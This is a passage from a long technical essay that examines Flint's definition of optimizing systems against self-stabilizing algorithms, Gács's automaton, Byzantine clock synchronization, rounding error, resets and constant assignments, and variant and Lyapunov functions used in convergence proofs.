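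Another of their rules removes errors by squeezing them rather than eroding them from one corner. A 0 converts the cells above and below it to 0, while a 1 converts the cells to its left and right to 1. An island of 0s among 1s therefore gets taller and narrower until its width reaches zero, and an island of 1s among 0s gets wider and flatter. The number of wrong cells in an island may increase before the island disappears, much as Newton's method can first move away from a root. Lake and Ro's simulations showed that this rule preserves its stored bit without a common clock, and Chakraborty and Lee have now proved it.

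### Gács's automaton

In a single row of cells, an island of errors, such as a large block of 1s among 0s, has only two ends. A cell at the left end has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and the same would be true if the 0s were the errors, so the cell's neighbors don't indicate which block is the error. Noise moves the two ends at random, so the island may take very long to close, and new islands appear in the meantime. For years, researchers conjectured that every row in which noise can cause any change must eventually lose all information about its starting state.

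Gács refuted the conjecture by organizing the cells into blocks. Each block acts as one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. Blocks of those blocks form a third, and so on without end. A block corrects a few errors among its own cells. A large cluster of errors is rare, and it damages a single cell at a higher level, which the level above repairs.

Each cell stores its block membership in its state rather than in a fixed label, so noise corrupts this information like everything else, and the rule has to rebuild blocks from fragments of any size. Gács describes a large part of the problem as self-stabilization. Cells that don't belong to a complete block die off, and the gap they leave either heals promptly or grows until it covers the whole damaged block, which neighbouring blocks can then rebuild.

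For a row of N cells, the chance that a given stored symbol is wrong at time t is at most

d·ε + t·ε^h(N)

where d is a constant and h(N) grows without limit as N does, though more slowly than any fixed power of N. The first term is a small error rate that doesn't get worse with time. The second does, but in a long row it stays negligible for an enormous number of steps. The description of the automaton in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) as stable "against any amount of noise" goes too far, because the bound becomes useless once ε is not small compared with 1/d.

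Lake and Ro say Gács's automaton is so complicated that even implementing it on a computer has been too daunting. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (2024) describes a much simpler one by Boris Tsirelson. It also arranges cells in a hierarchy, but its rule varies with place and time, and this variation sets each cell's role. Noise affects only the stored bits, not the rule, so it can't break the hierarchy. Gács's construction is difficult mostly because it stores the hierarchy in the cells' states, where faults can corrupt it, instead of in the rule.

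### Rounding error

Rounding disturbs a numerical method at every step, but each disturbance is small. Suppose each step multiplies the error by at most c, with c below 1, and rounding then adds at most δ. An error E becomes at most cE + δ. If E is at most δ/(1 − c), the next error is too, so once the estimate is within that distance of the answer, rounding can't push it beyond that distance. A larger error shrinks towards that limit at each step.

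| Method | Error factor c per step | Limit on the final error |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method close to √2 | about 0 | about δ |
| The two-variable Jacobi rule | 0.5 | 2δ |
| Flint's gradient descent close to √2 | 0.984 | 62.5δ |
| Value iteration with a discount factor of 0.99 | 0.99 | 100δ |

For the gradient program, the limit is the distance from √2 at which the estimate stalled. If the rounding errors were random and independent instead of always pushing the same way, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be about 5.6 times the typical size of one rounding error. Recovery time matters here too, because a method that removes errors more slowly has more of them left at any moment.

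Faster convergence doesn't help when the computer can't calculate the function accurately enough. For x² − 2, a rounding error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the value shifts the apparent root by only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, because the graph crosses zero steeply. But the graph of x² − 2x + 1 only touches zero, at x = 1. At 10⁻⁸ from that root, the function's true value is 10⁻¹⁶, about as large as the rounding errors made in adding up its terms. Closer than that, the computed value is mostly rounding error, so Newton's method can be trusted to give only about eight correct digits of the root, although each estimate has sixteen.

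A contraction stays near its fixed point despite rounding because each rounding error has a maximum size. If that maximum is δ and the contraction factor is c, an iteration that comes within δ/(1 − c) of the fixed point always stays within that distance. A finite memory has no such guarantee against bit flips. Any number of bits can flip at once, so the only set of states the memory is certain never to leave is the set of all states.

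### Faults in the program

So far, faults have changed the state but not the rule. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint gives a physical example in which the rule changes. A ball in a valley will roll back to the bottom after a push, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube. Its position was in the ball's basin of attraction, but that basin no longer exists. Kosoy's argument assumes that the same rule applies before and after the perturbation, so it doesn't cover this case.

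The argument does apply if the configuration includes the rule, as it does when Flint counts every atom in the computer. The cube is then outside the basin, and so is a computer with a damaged program. With this change, the logic of the objection holds, but the basin is much harder to find, because finding it requires working out what every damaged version of the program would do.

Engineers can enlarge that basin. Suppose the halving program is stored in ordinary memory, and a fault changes its instruction from "halve" to "double". If a timer reloads the program from read-only memory every 1,000 steps, the register returns to 0 within 1,010 steps of the fault. The timer must not depend on the program, or the same fault could disable it, and it must count down to a reload from any value it can hold. A ten-bit timer can delay the reload by at most 1,023 steps, whatever value a fault leaves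 in it.

In the 2000s, Shlomi Dolev and his colleagues developed this idea for real computers. Reloading an operating system helps only if the processor is still executing instructions, and a fault could leave the processor in an unintended state in which it doesn't fetch the next instruction. Dolev and Yinnon Haviv therefore worked on processors that return to normal operation from any internal state. Dolev and Reuven Yagel worked on operating systems that run on such processors and repair themselves, for instance by regularly reinstalling their own code. Each layer can recover because the layer below it does, and the lowest layer always relies on something that faults are assumed not to change, such as the wiring and the read-only copy of the code.

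### Machines that never stop lying

Tixeuil lists faults in a machine's code by severity. A crashed machine stops for good. Other faulty machines fail to send or receive some messages, repeat actions, or perform them in the wrong order. With the worst kind of fault, called Byzantine, a machine may do anything, as if an opponent had taken it over.

One permanently Byzantine machine can prevent Dijkstra's ring from stabilizing. Whenever machine 3 copies machine 2's number, a malicious machine 2 can change that number again, which gives machine 3 a new privilege. The convergence proof assumes that faults eventually stop, and here they never do. Self-stabilization helps only after somebody removes the faulty machine and reconnects the ring. The ring then recovers from whatever state the malicious machine left behind, without anyone restarting the other machines.

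Markarian and Panthakkan treat self-stabilizing algorithms and algorithms that withstand malicious participants as separate classes. The second kind usually assumes a good starting state and limits how many machines are faulty, but it doesn't need the faults to end. Tixeuil reports that attempts to combine the two have mostly produced impossibility proofs.

Some later work aims only to limit how far the damage spreads. In network colouring, a malicious machine can keep choosing the same colour as its neighbours, but the task places no condition on machines two links apart, so an algorithm may be able to confine the damage to the immediate neighbours. Building a tree that spans the network is harder, because whether one machine has chosen a suitable parent can depend on choices at the far end of the network, and no algorithm can guarantee a fixed limit on how far the damage spreads. A weaker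 guarantee is that the malicious machine can disrupt the others only finitely many times, even if it acts forever, although nobody can predict when the last disruption will come.

Clock synchronization is the best-known task for which an algorithm can provide both guarantees. Dolev and Jennifer Welch designed randomized algorithms that, if fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine, bring the clocks of the rest into agreement from any starting state. The clocks count up to a maximum and then return to 0.

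The proportion of malicious machines matters, as a small example shows. Suppose three machines, one of them malicious, report their clocks to each other at every tick of a common pulse. An honest machine adds 1 to its clock if at least two of the three clocks, including its own, show the same value as its own. If the honest clocks are at 5 and 9, the malicious machine can report 5 to the first and 9 to the second. Both honest machines then add 1, and their clocks stay four apart for as long as the malicious machine keeps doing this.

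With four machines, a machine can require that three clocks agree. Any two groups of three share at least two machines, and at least one of those is honest and reports the same number to every machine. So if two honest machines each see three clocks agree, they see the same number. Suppose a machine that doesn't see three clocks agree resets its own clock to 0.

The faulty machine can still keep the working machines' clocks from ever agreeing. If those clocks are at 1, 0 and 0, it can report 0 to only one of the two machines at 0. That machine finds three clocks at 0, counting its own, and moves to 1. The other two don't find three clocks in agreement, so they go to 0 or stay there. The working machines again have one clock at 1 and two at 0, and the faulty machine can repeat this forever.

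Tossing coins breaks this cycle. Suppose a machine that has reset to 0 must toss a coin before it starts to count, even if it has support. Half the time, the machine that the liar chose stays at 0, so all three honest clocks are at 0. All three then toss coins, and there is a one in eight chance that they all move to 1 together. From then on they count in step, because three honest machines give one another enough support whatever the liar reports. If the coins don't agree, the machines try again. Each extra honest machine halves the chance that all the coins agree, so in a scheme like this the expected recovery time grows exponentially with the number of machines.

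## Do resets, constant assignments and one-step solutions count as optimizing?

The honest clocks recover partly by going back to 0 whenever they can't find agreement. A much simpler program does nothing but write 0 to its register at every step, and it satisfies every clause of Flint's definition. Its basin is the whole configuration space, its target set is a single state, and its register returns to 0 one step after any overwrite, whereas the halving rule can take ten steps.

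The same trick gives square roots. A loop that keeps repeating

x ← 1.41421356

always holds √2 correct to nine digits. If any bit of x flips, the loop repairs it in one step, whereas some flips defeat both Newton's method and Flint's program. In numerical terms the loop is an extreme contraction with a factor of 0, because any two estimates become equal after one step. But the program does nothing towards finding the root. Whoever wrote the line had already found it.

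Flint would probably count such programs as optimizing systems. When a reader asked about a black hole that swallows its galaxy, he agreed that it qualified, and added that his definition was not yet a very good account of agency. It is harder to say how much optimization these programs do. Another reader pointed out that a program that sets a variable to 0 looks more powerful when the variable is longer, although its task is no harder.

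### Dummy variables

That reader also showed how to make any system look like a powerful optimizer. The ten-bit register whose rule leaves every number unchanged fails Flint's definition because its target set is as large as its basin. If the system also has ten extra bits that the program clears at each step and never uses, it has 1,048,576 possible configurations. After one step it is always in one of the 1,024 where the extra bits are 0, so the basin is 1,024 times as large as the target set. With a hundred extra bits, the basin would be about 10³⁰ times as large. Overwriting the original register doesn't take the system out of the target set, because the target set includes every value of that register.

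The reader suggested applying Occam's razor by choosing the simplest configuration space that describes the system, but doubted that this would settle the matter, because observers can disagree about what is simple. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, similarly depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data. The reader hoped for a comparable guarantee about optimization but suspected there might not be one.

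A simplicity requirement would not exclude the dummy bits anyway. "Clear a million bits" is hardly longer than "clear ten bits", so going from ten dummy bits to a million adds only about 17 bits to the description but about a million bits to the apparent optimization. *The ground of optimization* requires configurations to be physical arrangements of atoms, which excludes dimensions that exist only in the description. But a program can clear a real block of memory, whose bits do converge, so this requirement doesn't exclude all dummy bits.

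Those bits are dummies because nobody cares about them. A third reader raised the same problem with a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution. The bar is an optimizing system under Flint's definition, and the reader concluded that people would have to decide for themselves which cases were interesting.

### What does "smaller" mean?

Flint told one reader that the size of the target set relative to the basin could measure the degree of optimization. For a finite register, this is easy to calculate in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the basin's size divided by the target set's size. A rule that changes 5 to 6 and leaves every other number alone has 1,023 target states and a basin of 1,024, so it meets the definition. But it scores only about 0.0014 bits, compared with 10 bits for the halving rule.

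For real numbers, counting fails. DragonGod, who writes about optimization under that name, observed that a square-root algorithm may take all the positive numbers into a small interval around the root, and that the two sets are the same size. The formula

t → √2 − 0.001 + 0.002·t/(1 + t)

pairs every positive number t with exactly one number within 0.001 of √2, and leaves none over. By the standard way of comparing infinite sets, neither is smaller.

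The target and the basin do differ in length, since the target interval is 0.002 long and the basin, all the positive numbers, is infinitely long. But length depends on the scale. If we record x/(1 + x), which carries the same information as x, the basin has length 1 and the interval about 0.0003. The target's share of the basin rises from zero to about 3 parts in 10,000, although the algorithm hasn't changed.

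DragonGod proposed comparing probabilities instead. If the system was likely to be in the target set anyway, moving there shows little optimization, however few states the set contains. The probabilities have to describe what would happen without the rule, because probabilities measured from the running system give a good optimizer a low score. The halving register, with one fault per hundred steps, is at 0 at least 90% of the time, so by that measure finding it at 0 would count for at most 0.15 bits. For a register without the rule, one can assume random bits, but it is hard to say what the alternative is for a building site.

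A colleague of another reader, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, objected to the size requirement altogether. She imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Sooner or later all the water is in the bottle. If the describer takes the basin to be the states with all the water inside, as Flint does for an ordinary cap, the system fails his definition. If the basin includes the rest of the room, it passes, and the bottle behaves identically in both cases. She thought the behaviour should decide. (No passive cap could work like this, because it would lower the disorder of a sealed room, but a powered one could.)

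Her example is a good argument against letting the describer choose the basin. If the basin must contain every state from which the system reaches the target, her cap's basin is the whole room and an ordinary cap's is only the inside of the bottle. The describer still chooses the target and the configuration space, so the dummy bits can still be added.

### Resetting everything

Dijkstra excluded systems in which every state is legitimate, but this doesn't exclude the crudest kind of repair, a reset to a fixed state. His ring of four machines with four values each has 16 legitimate states and 240 others. If a machine that gets its turn in one of those 240 states sets all four machines to 2, and in a legitimate state makes its usual move, the ring always recovers in one move. Dijkstra's own algorithm can need more than a dozen.

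Dijkstra's third condition, that each privilege must occur in some legitimate state, rules out a special "reset" privilege that appears only after a fault. Making the reset part of the ordinary moves would avoid this problem, but his model would still not allow the design, because each machine can read only its neighbours and change only itself.

Since then, researchers have made resets work under that restriction. In 1990, Shmuel Katz and Kenneth Perry described a general method that repeatedly collects a snapshot of all the machines' states, checks whether it is legitimate, and restarts everything if it isn't. A fault can also damage the parts that take snapshots and do the restarting, so both have to be self-stabilizing.

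Arora and Gouda's *Distributed reset* (1994) builds the restarting part from three self-stabilizing layers. The machines elect a leader, build a tree of links rooted at the leader, and use the tree to spread the reset. *review distributed reset*, a summary of the paper, describes the result as extra code that needs no new machines or channels. The code sends a request up the tree to the root, the reset down, and reports of completion back up.

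The machines don't all restart at the same moment, so the system may never be exactly in the chosen starting state. *Distributed reset* (1990), the conference version, guarantees only that the system will be in a state it could have reached from the chosen one. If the ring restarts from (0, 0, 0, 0), machine 0 may already have moved to 1 by the time machine 3 resets. The resulting state, (1, 0, 0, 0), meets the guarantee because the system can reach it from the starting state in one move.

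A reset can also finish too early. Kulkarni and Arora (1998), in *Multitolerance in Distributed Reset*, call a reset safe if it never completes without having reset every machine. Safety is possible when machines only stop and are later repaired, but not always when faults can corrupt memory arbitrarily. Suppose machine A is waiting for machine B to report, and a fault changes A's memory to show that the report has arrived. A then tells the root that its branch is done while B still holds its old data. No rule that reads only A's memory can prevent this, because that memory would be the same if B had reported. A later reset can still repair B.

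A program with a reset can therefore be self-stabilizing whether or not the original program had any tendency to recover, but the reset discards whatever the system was storing. Suppose the Hamming memory wrote 0000000 whenever a check failed. All 128 words would still lead to a codeword in at most one step, so the memory would be just as self-stabilizing as before, but a single flipped bit would erase the data. The two designs differ only if the target is the stored word rather than any codeword. The Hamming code then has a basin of eight words, and the reset has a basin of one, except when the stored word is 0000000.

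Flint's builders could work the same way. If they demolished the house and started again whenever a wall went missing, they would still end up with a house, as long as walls went missing rarely enough for them to finish.

### A solver with no first guess

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, raised the opposite problem in a comment on Flint's essay. He described a program that minimizes a convex function by differentiating its formula and solving for the point where the slope is zero. For x² − 6x the slope is 2x − 6, so the answer is 3. The program doesn't start with a guess and improve it. Wentworth thought the program was plainly optimizing, but that Flint's definition excluded it because the definition requires a starting state and a final state in the same space.

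Flint called the case fascinating and said he would like to write an essay about it. The discussion then turned to formulas that contain an iteration, such as the quadratic formula, whose square root a computer may calculate iteratively. Wentworth replied that such an iteration solves a subproblem and optimizes something different from what the whole program optimizes. He thought this mattered for AI, because a system could combine iterative solutions of small problems non-iteratively, and aligning the parts might then not align the whole.

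Flint also asked whether the dependence on time was more than inelegant. Wentworth answered that the problem "find the x that makes f largest" doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if solving it had to. His examples included a program that tests many candidates in parallel and keeps the best, and a heap, which stores numbers in a tree so that they get better along every path towards the root, even when nothing in the tree is changing. Another commenter preferred to use "maximizer" for anything that finds the highest value and "optimizer" only for something that improves a state step by step.

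In a separate discussion, someone asked Wentworth why the computer's initial state couldn't serve as the starting point, since running the program is a path through the computer's configurations. Wentworth replied that the initial and final states might not overlap, whereas Flint requires the target set to lie inside the set of starting states.

A small version of the solver shows that the reply isn't decisive. Suppose x is a ten-bit register and the program has one line, x ← 3, derived from the formula. Its configuration consists of x and a marker that shows whether the line has run. The 1,024 possible states before the line runs all lead to the final state, "run, with x = 3". The final state doesn't change, so it also belongs to the basin, the set of states that end up in the target. The basin therefore has 1,025 states, and the target contains only the final one.

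The solver even tolerates changes to x before the line runs, but it doesn't correct any made afterwards. Flint's square-root program also stops correcting its estimate once it has finished. The main difference is that his program takes about 1,300 passes to finish.

If the solver runs in a loop, the distinction between one step and many disappears. Newton's method for minimization subtracts the slope divided by the rate at which the slope changes. For x² − 6x this gives

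x → x − (2x − 6)/2 = 3

from any starting point. Newton's method and the algebraic solution are the same rule here, and both are the same as the constant assignment x ← 3. The three programs produce identical runs from every value of x, so no perturbation of x can separate the one that contains the answer from those that work it out.

### Changing the question

One way to separate them, which neither Flint nor the commenters discussed here proposed, is to perturb the problem as well. Let the state include a number a, which the program reads but never changes, and require x to end up at √a. Then change a from 2 to 9 while each of these programs is running in a loop. (The gradient program is Flint's, with a in place of 2 and without its stopping test.)

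| Program | x after one step | x after five steps | Where x settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | 3.889 | 3.000 | 3 |
| Gradient descent | 1.454 | 1.616 | 3 |
| Algebraic solver, x ← √a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Constant assignment, x ← 1.41421356 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The solver in the table sets the slope 4x(x² − a) to zero and takes the positive solution, using the processor's square-root instruction. It passes because the loop reruns it. A solver that runs only once leaves x at 1.414 even after the question changes. If a person reruns it each time, the person and the solver together pass, which fits Flint's practice of considering the whole system. One of his readers similarly remarked that accounting programs produce correct accounts only together with someone who uses them.

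If a keeps changing, the programs also differ in how closely they track √a. Suppose a is near 2 and rises by 0.0001 per step, so that √a rises by about 0.000035. Newton's method stays within a billionth of the root, gradient descent trails it by about 0.002, and the constant assignment falls further behind at every step.

The target set is now the curve of all pairs in which x is √a. Newton's method reaches it from every pair of positive numbers, but the constant assignment reaches it, to within rounding, only when a is 2. Suppose a is a whole number from 0 to 1023 and the program has to find only the whole part of √a. The assignment x ← 1 is then right for 3 of the 1,024 possible values of a, which are 1, 2 and 3. Dummy bits don't help a program here, since clearing them doesn't bring x closer to √a.

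The test resembles retargetability, which means that a tiny change can give a system a new target, but the two can give different results. Someone can retarget the constant assignment by replacing 1.41421356 in its code with 3, but they have to know that 3 is the square root of 9. With Newton's method, they can enter 9 and the program computes the root.

When a reader suggested judging a system's generality by the number and variety of tasks it can solve, Flint pointed out a complication. A robot with one destination in its memory and the same robot with another are, strictly speaking, different objects, so it isn't obvious that a single object solves both tasks. He suggested thinking of a function that takes a goal and returns the object built for it. For these programs, it is simpler to treat the input a as part of the state, because changing a then moves one system to another point in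 its configuration space. But nothing in the program distinguishes a new input from a corrupted one. If a fault changes a from 2 to 9, Newton's method for square roots converges to 3 as reliably as if 9 had been the intended input.

### What the test lets through

In her review, Vanessa Kosoy argued that agency is optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer many environments towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. She wrote that if the definition leaves out learning, pandemics and runaway global warming become "optimization risks" alongside AI, although they need very different solutions.

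A program that follows a changed input falls well short of this, because it is given the value of a. To require learning, one could hide the formula and let the program only evaluate the function at points it selects. Wentworth's solver would then have nothing to differentiate. Gradient descent could still estimate the slope from two nearby values, but it would discard them after each step. A program designed for quadratic functions could evaluate the function at three points, work out the coefficients and go straight to the minimum. It would learn, in a small way, which problem it had been given, without approaching the answer gradually.

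Some systems have no input to change. Dijkstra's ring has no equivalent of a, so the test can't distinguish his rule from the version in which one machine resets all the others. The halving rule has no such input either, since its target is always 0.

A table of stored answers also passes. With 1,024 possible questions, a program can store every root, which amounts to 1,024 constant assignments. Limiting the program's length could exclude tables, since a table for every 64-bit value of a would take about 150 billion gigabytes, while Newton's rule fits on a line. But a length limit wouldn't exclude short calculations such as x ← a + 7, which gives the right x whenever a changes and recovers from any overwrite of x. This program always finds the minimum of (x − a − 7)², so by this test adding 7 counts as optimizing just as much as searching for that minimum by gradient descent does.

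## Does every converging algorithm reduce some quantity, and can it be found?

The function (x − a − 7)² describes what x ← a + 7 does, whether or not the programmer had it in mind. Several readers of Flint's essay wanted to build such functions into the definition. One noticed that Flint had not defined what it means to evolve towards the target. If a system only has to get closer, something must measure closeness, and a measure that ranks every state makes it unnecessary to separate target states from the rest. The reader suggested replacing the target set with a utility function. An optimizing system would then be one that keeps raising its score despite perturbations. This would also cover goals that have no final state, such as travelling as fast as possible.

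Flint replied that every system would then qualify, because one can always find some ordering of states that the system climbs. He considered accepting only orderings with a short description, but thought this risky. The reader gave the counterexample of a box with a rock in it, in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing happens there, even after someone takes the rock out, so the system never raises any score. Flint agreed that the system fits only a constant utility function and that its degree of optimization should be zero.

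Dovetail describes a related difficulty, which is that someone could claim the exact outcome of any run of any system was the goal. The group doesn't think this is a serious challenge, but it expects a good definition to explain why. For algorithms, one can work out how much of Flint's reply is right.

### The number of moves left

Suppose a program has finitely many states, and every run reaches a legitimate state whatever the daemon does. For each state s, let V(s) be the largest number of moves the daemon can force before the program reaches a legitimate state.

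This largest number always exists. A run can't visit the same illegitimate state twice, because the daemon could then repeat the moves in between forever and the program would never recover. So a run can't make more moves before reaching a legitimate state than there are illegitimate states.

V also falls by at least 1 at every move. If a move leads from s to t, the daemon can make that move and then force V(t) more, so V(s) is at least V(t) + 1.

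V is therefore a variant function, which assigns each state a non-negative whole number that falls at every move until the program reaches a legitimate state. Conversely, any program with a variant function must recover, because a non-negative whole number can't keep falling forever. A finite program thus recovers from every state exactly when it has a variant function, so a definition that required the system to reduce some quantity would not exclude any finite program that recovers.

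Flint's idea of allowing only short descriptions doesn't help, because "the number of moves this rule still needs" is a short description that works for every rule.

But Flint's reply was too sweeping. When a system returns to an earlier state, its score returns to its earlier value, so any rise along the way must have been undone. The wrapping counter cycles through all 1,024 of its numbers, so the only score it never lowers is a constant one. In a finite system without a daemon, every state either lies on a cycle or leads into one, and the number of steps to the cycle falls until the system gets there. Such a system reduces nothing only if every state lies on a cycle, which means that no two states have the same next state. The microscopic laws of physics share this feature, so a quantity that falls in a physical system usually has to leave out some detail, such as the motion of individual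 molecules.

With infinitely many choices, there may be no longest run. Suppose a register shows a question mark, the daemon's first move replaces it with any whole number, and the program then counts down to 0. Every run ends, but there is no limit on how long a run can be. A quantity that falls at every step must therefore start at a value greater than every whole number, such as the ordinal ω. A quantity with ordinal values can still fall only finitely many times.

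V is also the smallest variant function whose values are non-negative whole numbers. The daemon can force V(s) moves from state s, and any such function must fall by at least 1 on each move, so it must start at V(s) or higher. For Dijkstra's ring of four machines with four possible values each, the maximum of V is 13, which is the exact number of moves in the worst case. Calculating V requires exploring all the states, so people who prove convergence usually look for a larger quantity with a simple formula.

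### Lyapunov functions

Dynamical systems theory has used quantities like this since Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892. A Lyapunov function is 0 at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system moves. For a contraction, the distance to the fixed point is a Lyapunov function. Calculating that distance requires knowing the fixed point, but a program can always measure the length of its latest step, which also shrinks by at least the factor c each time.

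In Flint's square-root program, the objective (x² − 2)² falls on every pass until the estimate reaches a root, provided the start is nonzero and inside the outer edge of the basin. Newton's method for the same equation doesn't reduce the objective at every step. Its first step from 0.1 raises the objective from about 4 to about 9,800. The size of Cayley's w does fall at every step, and on this one it goes from 0.868 to 0.753.

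A Lyapunov function usually has to be continuous, so that neighbouring states have similar values, which makes it harder to find than V. In the counting register that adds 1 at each step until it returns from 1023 to 0 and stays there, V is 0 at the number 0 and 1,023 at the number 1. In a continuous version, a clock hand moves clockwise, slows as it approaches twelve, and stops there. It tends to twelve from every position, but any continuous quantity that never rises as the hand moves must be constant. Just past twelve, the quantity is almost equal to its value at twelve, and it must return to that value at the end of the circuit, so it can't fall in between without rising again.

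In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley proved that, for continuous systems on a closed and bounded region, such cases are the only obstacle. He called a state chain recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of small errors added along the way, however small the errors must be. Every position on the clock face is chain recurrent, because a tiny push at twelve sends the hand round again. Conley showed that there is always a continuous function that is constant on each connected group of chain recurrent states and decreases over time at every other state.

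If the rule halves x on the interval 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, only 0 is chain recurrent, and x is the quantity that falls. So a continuous objective that falls everywhere outside the target gives more information than a variant function, because it rules out systems like the clock hand, which reach the target but can leave it after an arbitrarily small push and then have to travel a long way back.

When a program tosses coins, the quantity only has to fall on average. In Herman's ring, the average number of rounds left serves as V, and for three tokens it equals McIver and Morgan's 4abc/n. For more tokens, Bruna and colleagues used what they call a Lyapunov function, which is only an upper bound on this average.

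### Reducing the wrong quantity

Someone who runs Newton's method to minimize a function expects the function's value to fall. Consider

f(x, y) = x² + (y² − 1)²

Its minima are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where f is 0. At (0, 0) the slope is also zero in both directions, but f is 1 there. The function curves upwards along x and downwards along y, so this point is a saddle. Newton's method for minimization takes x to 0 in one step, and y follows the rule

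y → 2y³/(3y² − 1)

The table follows a run from (0, 0.3). Its last column shows a modified method.

| Step | y under Newton's method | Value of f | Size of the slope | y under the modified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.828 | 1.09 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −0.074 | 0.989 | 0.29 | 0.674 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 1.688 |
| 3 | −0.000000001 | 1.000 | 0.000000004 | 1.274 |

Newton's method increases f at each step and converges quickly to the saddle. It does reduce the size of the slope, since it is a root-finder applied to the slope and every point of zero slope is a root. The method converges to the saddle from every start with |y| below 1/√5 (about 0.447). If |y| starts at exactly 1/√5, y alternates between 1/√5 and −1/√5. Smale's alpha test can certify that the method is approaching a point of zero slope, but not that the point is a minimum.

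*Critical Point Finding with Newton-MR by Analogy to Computing Square Roots* (Frye, 2019) explains why the same gap exists in the standard guarantees for gradient descent. They ensure that, for any small number ε, the squared size of the slope falls below ε after finitely many steps. A saddle meets this condition, however high the function's value there. Requiring also that no direction curves downwards excludes such saddles but still allows local minima with high values. Frye cites a proof that gradient descent with random noise ends at points where no direction curves downwards by more than a small amount.

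Gradient descent behaves differently from Newton's method near a saddle. From y = 0.3 with a step size of 0.1, it moves to 0.41, 0.55 and 0.70, and converges to 1. Its step is proportional to the slope, so it always moves downhill when the step size is small enough. Newton's step is the slope divided by the curvature, so negative curvature reverses its direction.

The modified method in the table divides by the absolute value of the curvature instead. After the steps shown, y goes to 1.069 and 1.006 and then converges to 1. Yann Dauphin and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2014 for functions of many variables, where the method has to take the absolute value along each principal direction of curvature separately. They argued that saddles, not poor local minima, are the main difficulty when a function has very many variables. As a rough illustration, suppose a function has ten variables,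 and each direction at a point of zero slope is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. Then only one such point in 1,024 would be a minimum.

Frye wanted to use Newton's method to find saddles in a neural network's loss function, the function that training minimizes. Saddles and other points of zero slope can help explain which training methods work best. One way to search for these points is to reduce the squared slope directly, but the search can get stuck. Suppose the slope is x³ − 2x + 2, the cubic on which Newton's method alternated between 0 and 1. At x = 0.816 the slope is 0.91, and moving slightly in either direction increases it, so a program that reduces the squared slope stops there even though the slope isn't zero. Newton's method started at 0 doesn't consistently reduce the squared slope, because the slope alternates between 2 and 1.

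Newton-MR, the algorithm that Frye describes, calculates its direction as Newton's method does, then shortens the step until the size of the slope falls by enough. This guarantees that the size of the slope keeps falling, but starting from 1 on the cubic above, the algorithm would still get stuck near 0.816. Other researchers designed Newton-MR for functions in which every point of zero slope is a minimum, so reducing the slope to zero also finds the minimum.

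### Proving that the quantity falls

A program's convergence can be hard to prove even when someone has guessed the right kind of quantity. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) argues that finding a quantity that never rises is easier than showing that it eventually falls from every state that isn't legitimate. Several proof attempts described there failed to show this. In Ghosh's system of seven identical machines, the number of privileges never rises, but it doesn't have to fall.

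The same work recommends a method called convergence stairs. The proof lists a series of properties, from one that every state has to legitimacy, and shows that the system always reaches each next property without losing the earlier ones. Each stair can have its own falling quantity, which is often simpler than a single quantity for the whole run.

A quantity with several parts can also serve as a variant function. *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan and Shoham, 2024) uses the example of a row of bits that counts down. A pointer starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing each 0 to a 1. When it reaches a 1, it changes it to a 0 and jumps back to the right-hand end. Starting from 100 (4 in binary), the row becomes 101, 111 and then 011 (3). The stored number goes 4, 5, 7, 3. It isn't a variant function because it rises before it falls.

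The proof instead pairs the number that the row held when the pointer was last at the right-hand end with the pointer's position, numbered 0 to 2 from the left. The pair goes (4, 2), (4, 1), (4, 0), (3, 2). It falls at every step in dictionary order, which compares the first parts and then, if those are equal, the second. No variant function that grows only like a power of the number of bits can work here, because counting n bits down from all 1s takes more than 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

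Lotan and Shoham wanted a computer to check proofs that hold for any number of machines. They used an SMT solver, a program that looks for a case in which a logical formula fails. If the formula states that every move reduces the quantity and the solver establishes that no such case exists, the formula is proved. But quantities for rings are often sums over all the machines, such as the weights in the proof for Dijkstra's ring, and the logic these solvers handle well can't express a sum of unknown length.

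They proved, without calculating the sum, that it falls. A privilege at machine i has a weight equal to the number of machines from i to the end of the ring. When the privilege moves to machine i + 1, its weight becomes the number of machines from i + 1 to the end. The second set of machines is the first without machine i, so it is smaller. If i + 1 already had a privilege, the two merge and the sum falls further. All the other weights stay the same. The solver can check these set comparisons for a ring of any size.

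For Dijkstra's ring, they split the proof into three stages, much like the proof by hand: machine 0 gets another turn, it gets a number that no other machine has, and only one privilege is left. The first and third stages use the same decreasing quantity, which tracks the privileges as they move towards machine 0. The second uses the distance between machine 0's number and a new one. They also verified Dijkstra's four-state and three-state solutions, which they believe no one had done with an SMT solver before. The four-state proof uses the number of privileges and then a bound on the number of moves until one disappears. The three-state proof needs a quantity with four parts. All their examples took less than ten minutes on a laptop, but people had to supply the quantities and, for the harder proofs, hints about which machines to compare.

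For a program of fixed size, a model checker can search for V automatically by exploring the states. It gives every legitimate state the number 0, then gives 1 to each other state whose moves all lead to states numbered 0, and so on. If every state gets a number, the program recovers, and the numbers are V. If some states never get one, the daemon can keep the program among them forever. A ring of four machines with four values each has only 256 states, but a ring of a hundred machines with a hundred values each has 10²⁰⁰, and even a complete check of that ring would prove nothing about a ring of 101.

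Proof assistants such as Coq can check a proof that covers networks of every size, but a person has to write the proof out in full. *A Framework for Certified Self-Stabilization* (2016) notes that researchers usually write proofs about self-stabilizing programs by hand, using informal reasoning. It provides general definitions and theorems in Coq, including some about quantities that decrease, and tests them on part of an algorithm that divides a network into clusters. The original proof assumed a weakly fair daemon, but the Coq proof needs only a weaker assumption.

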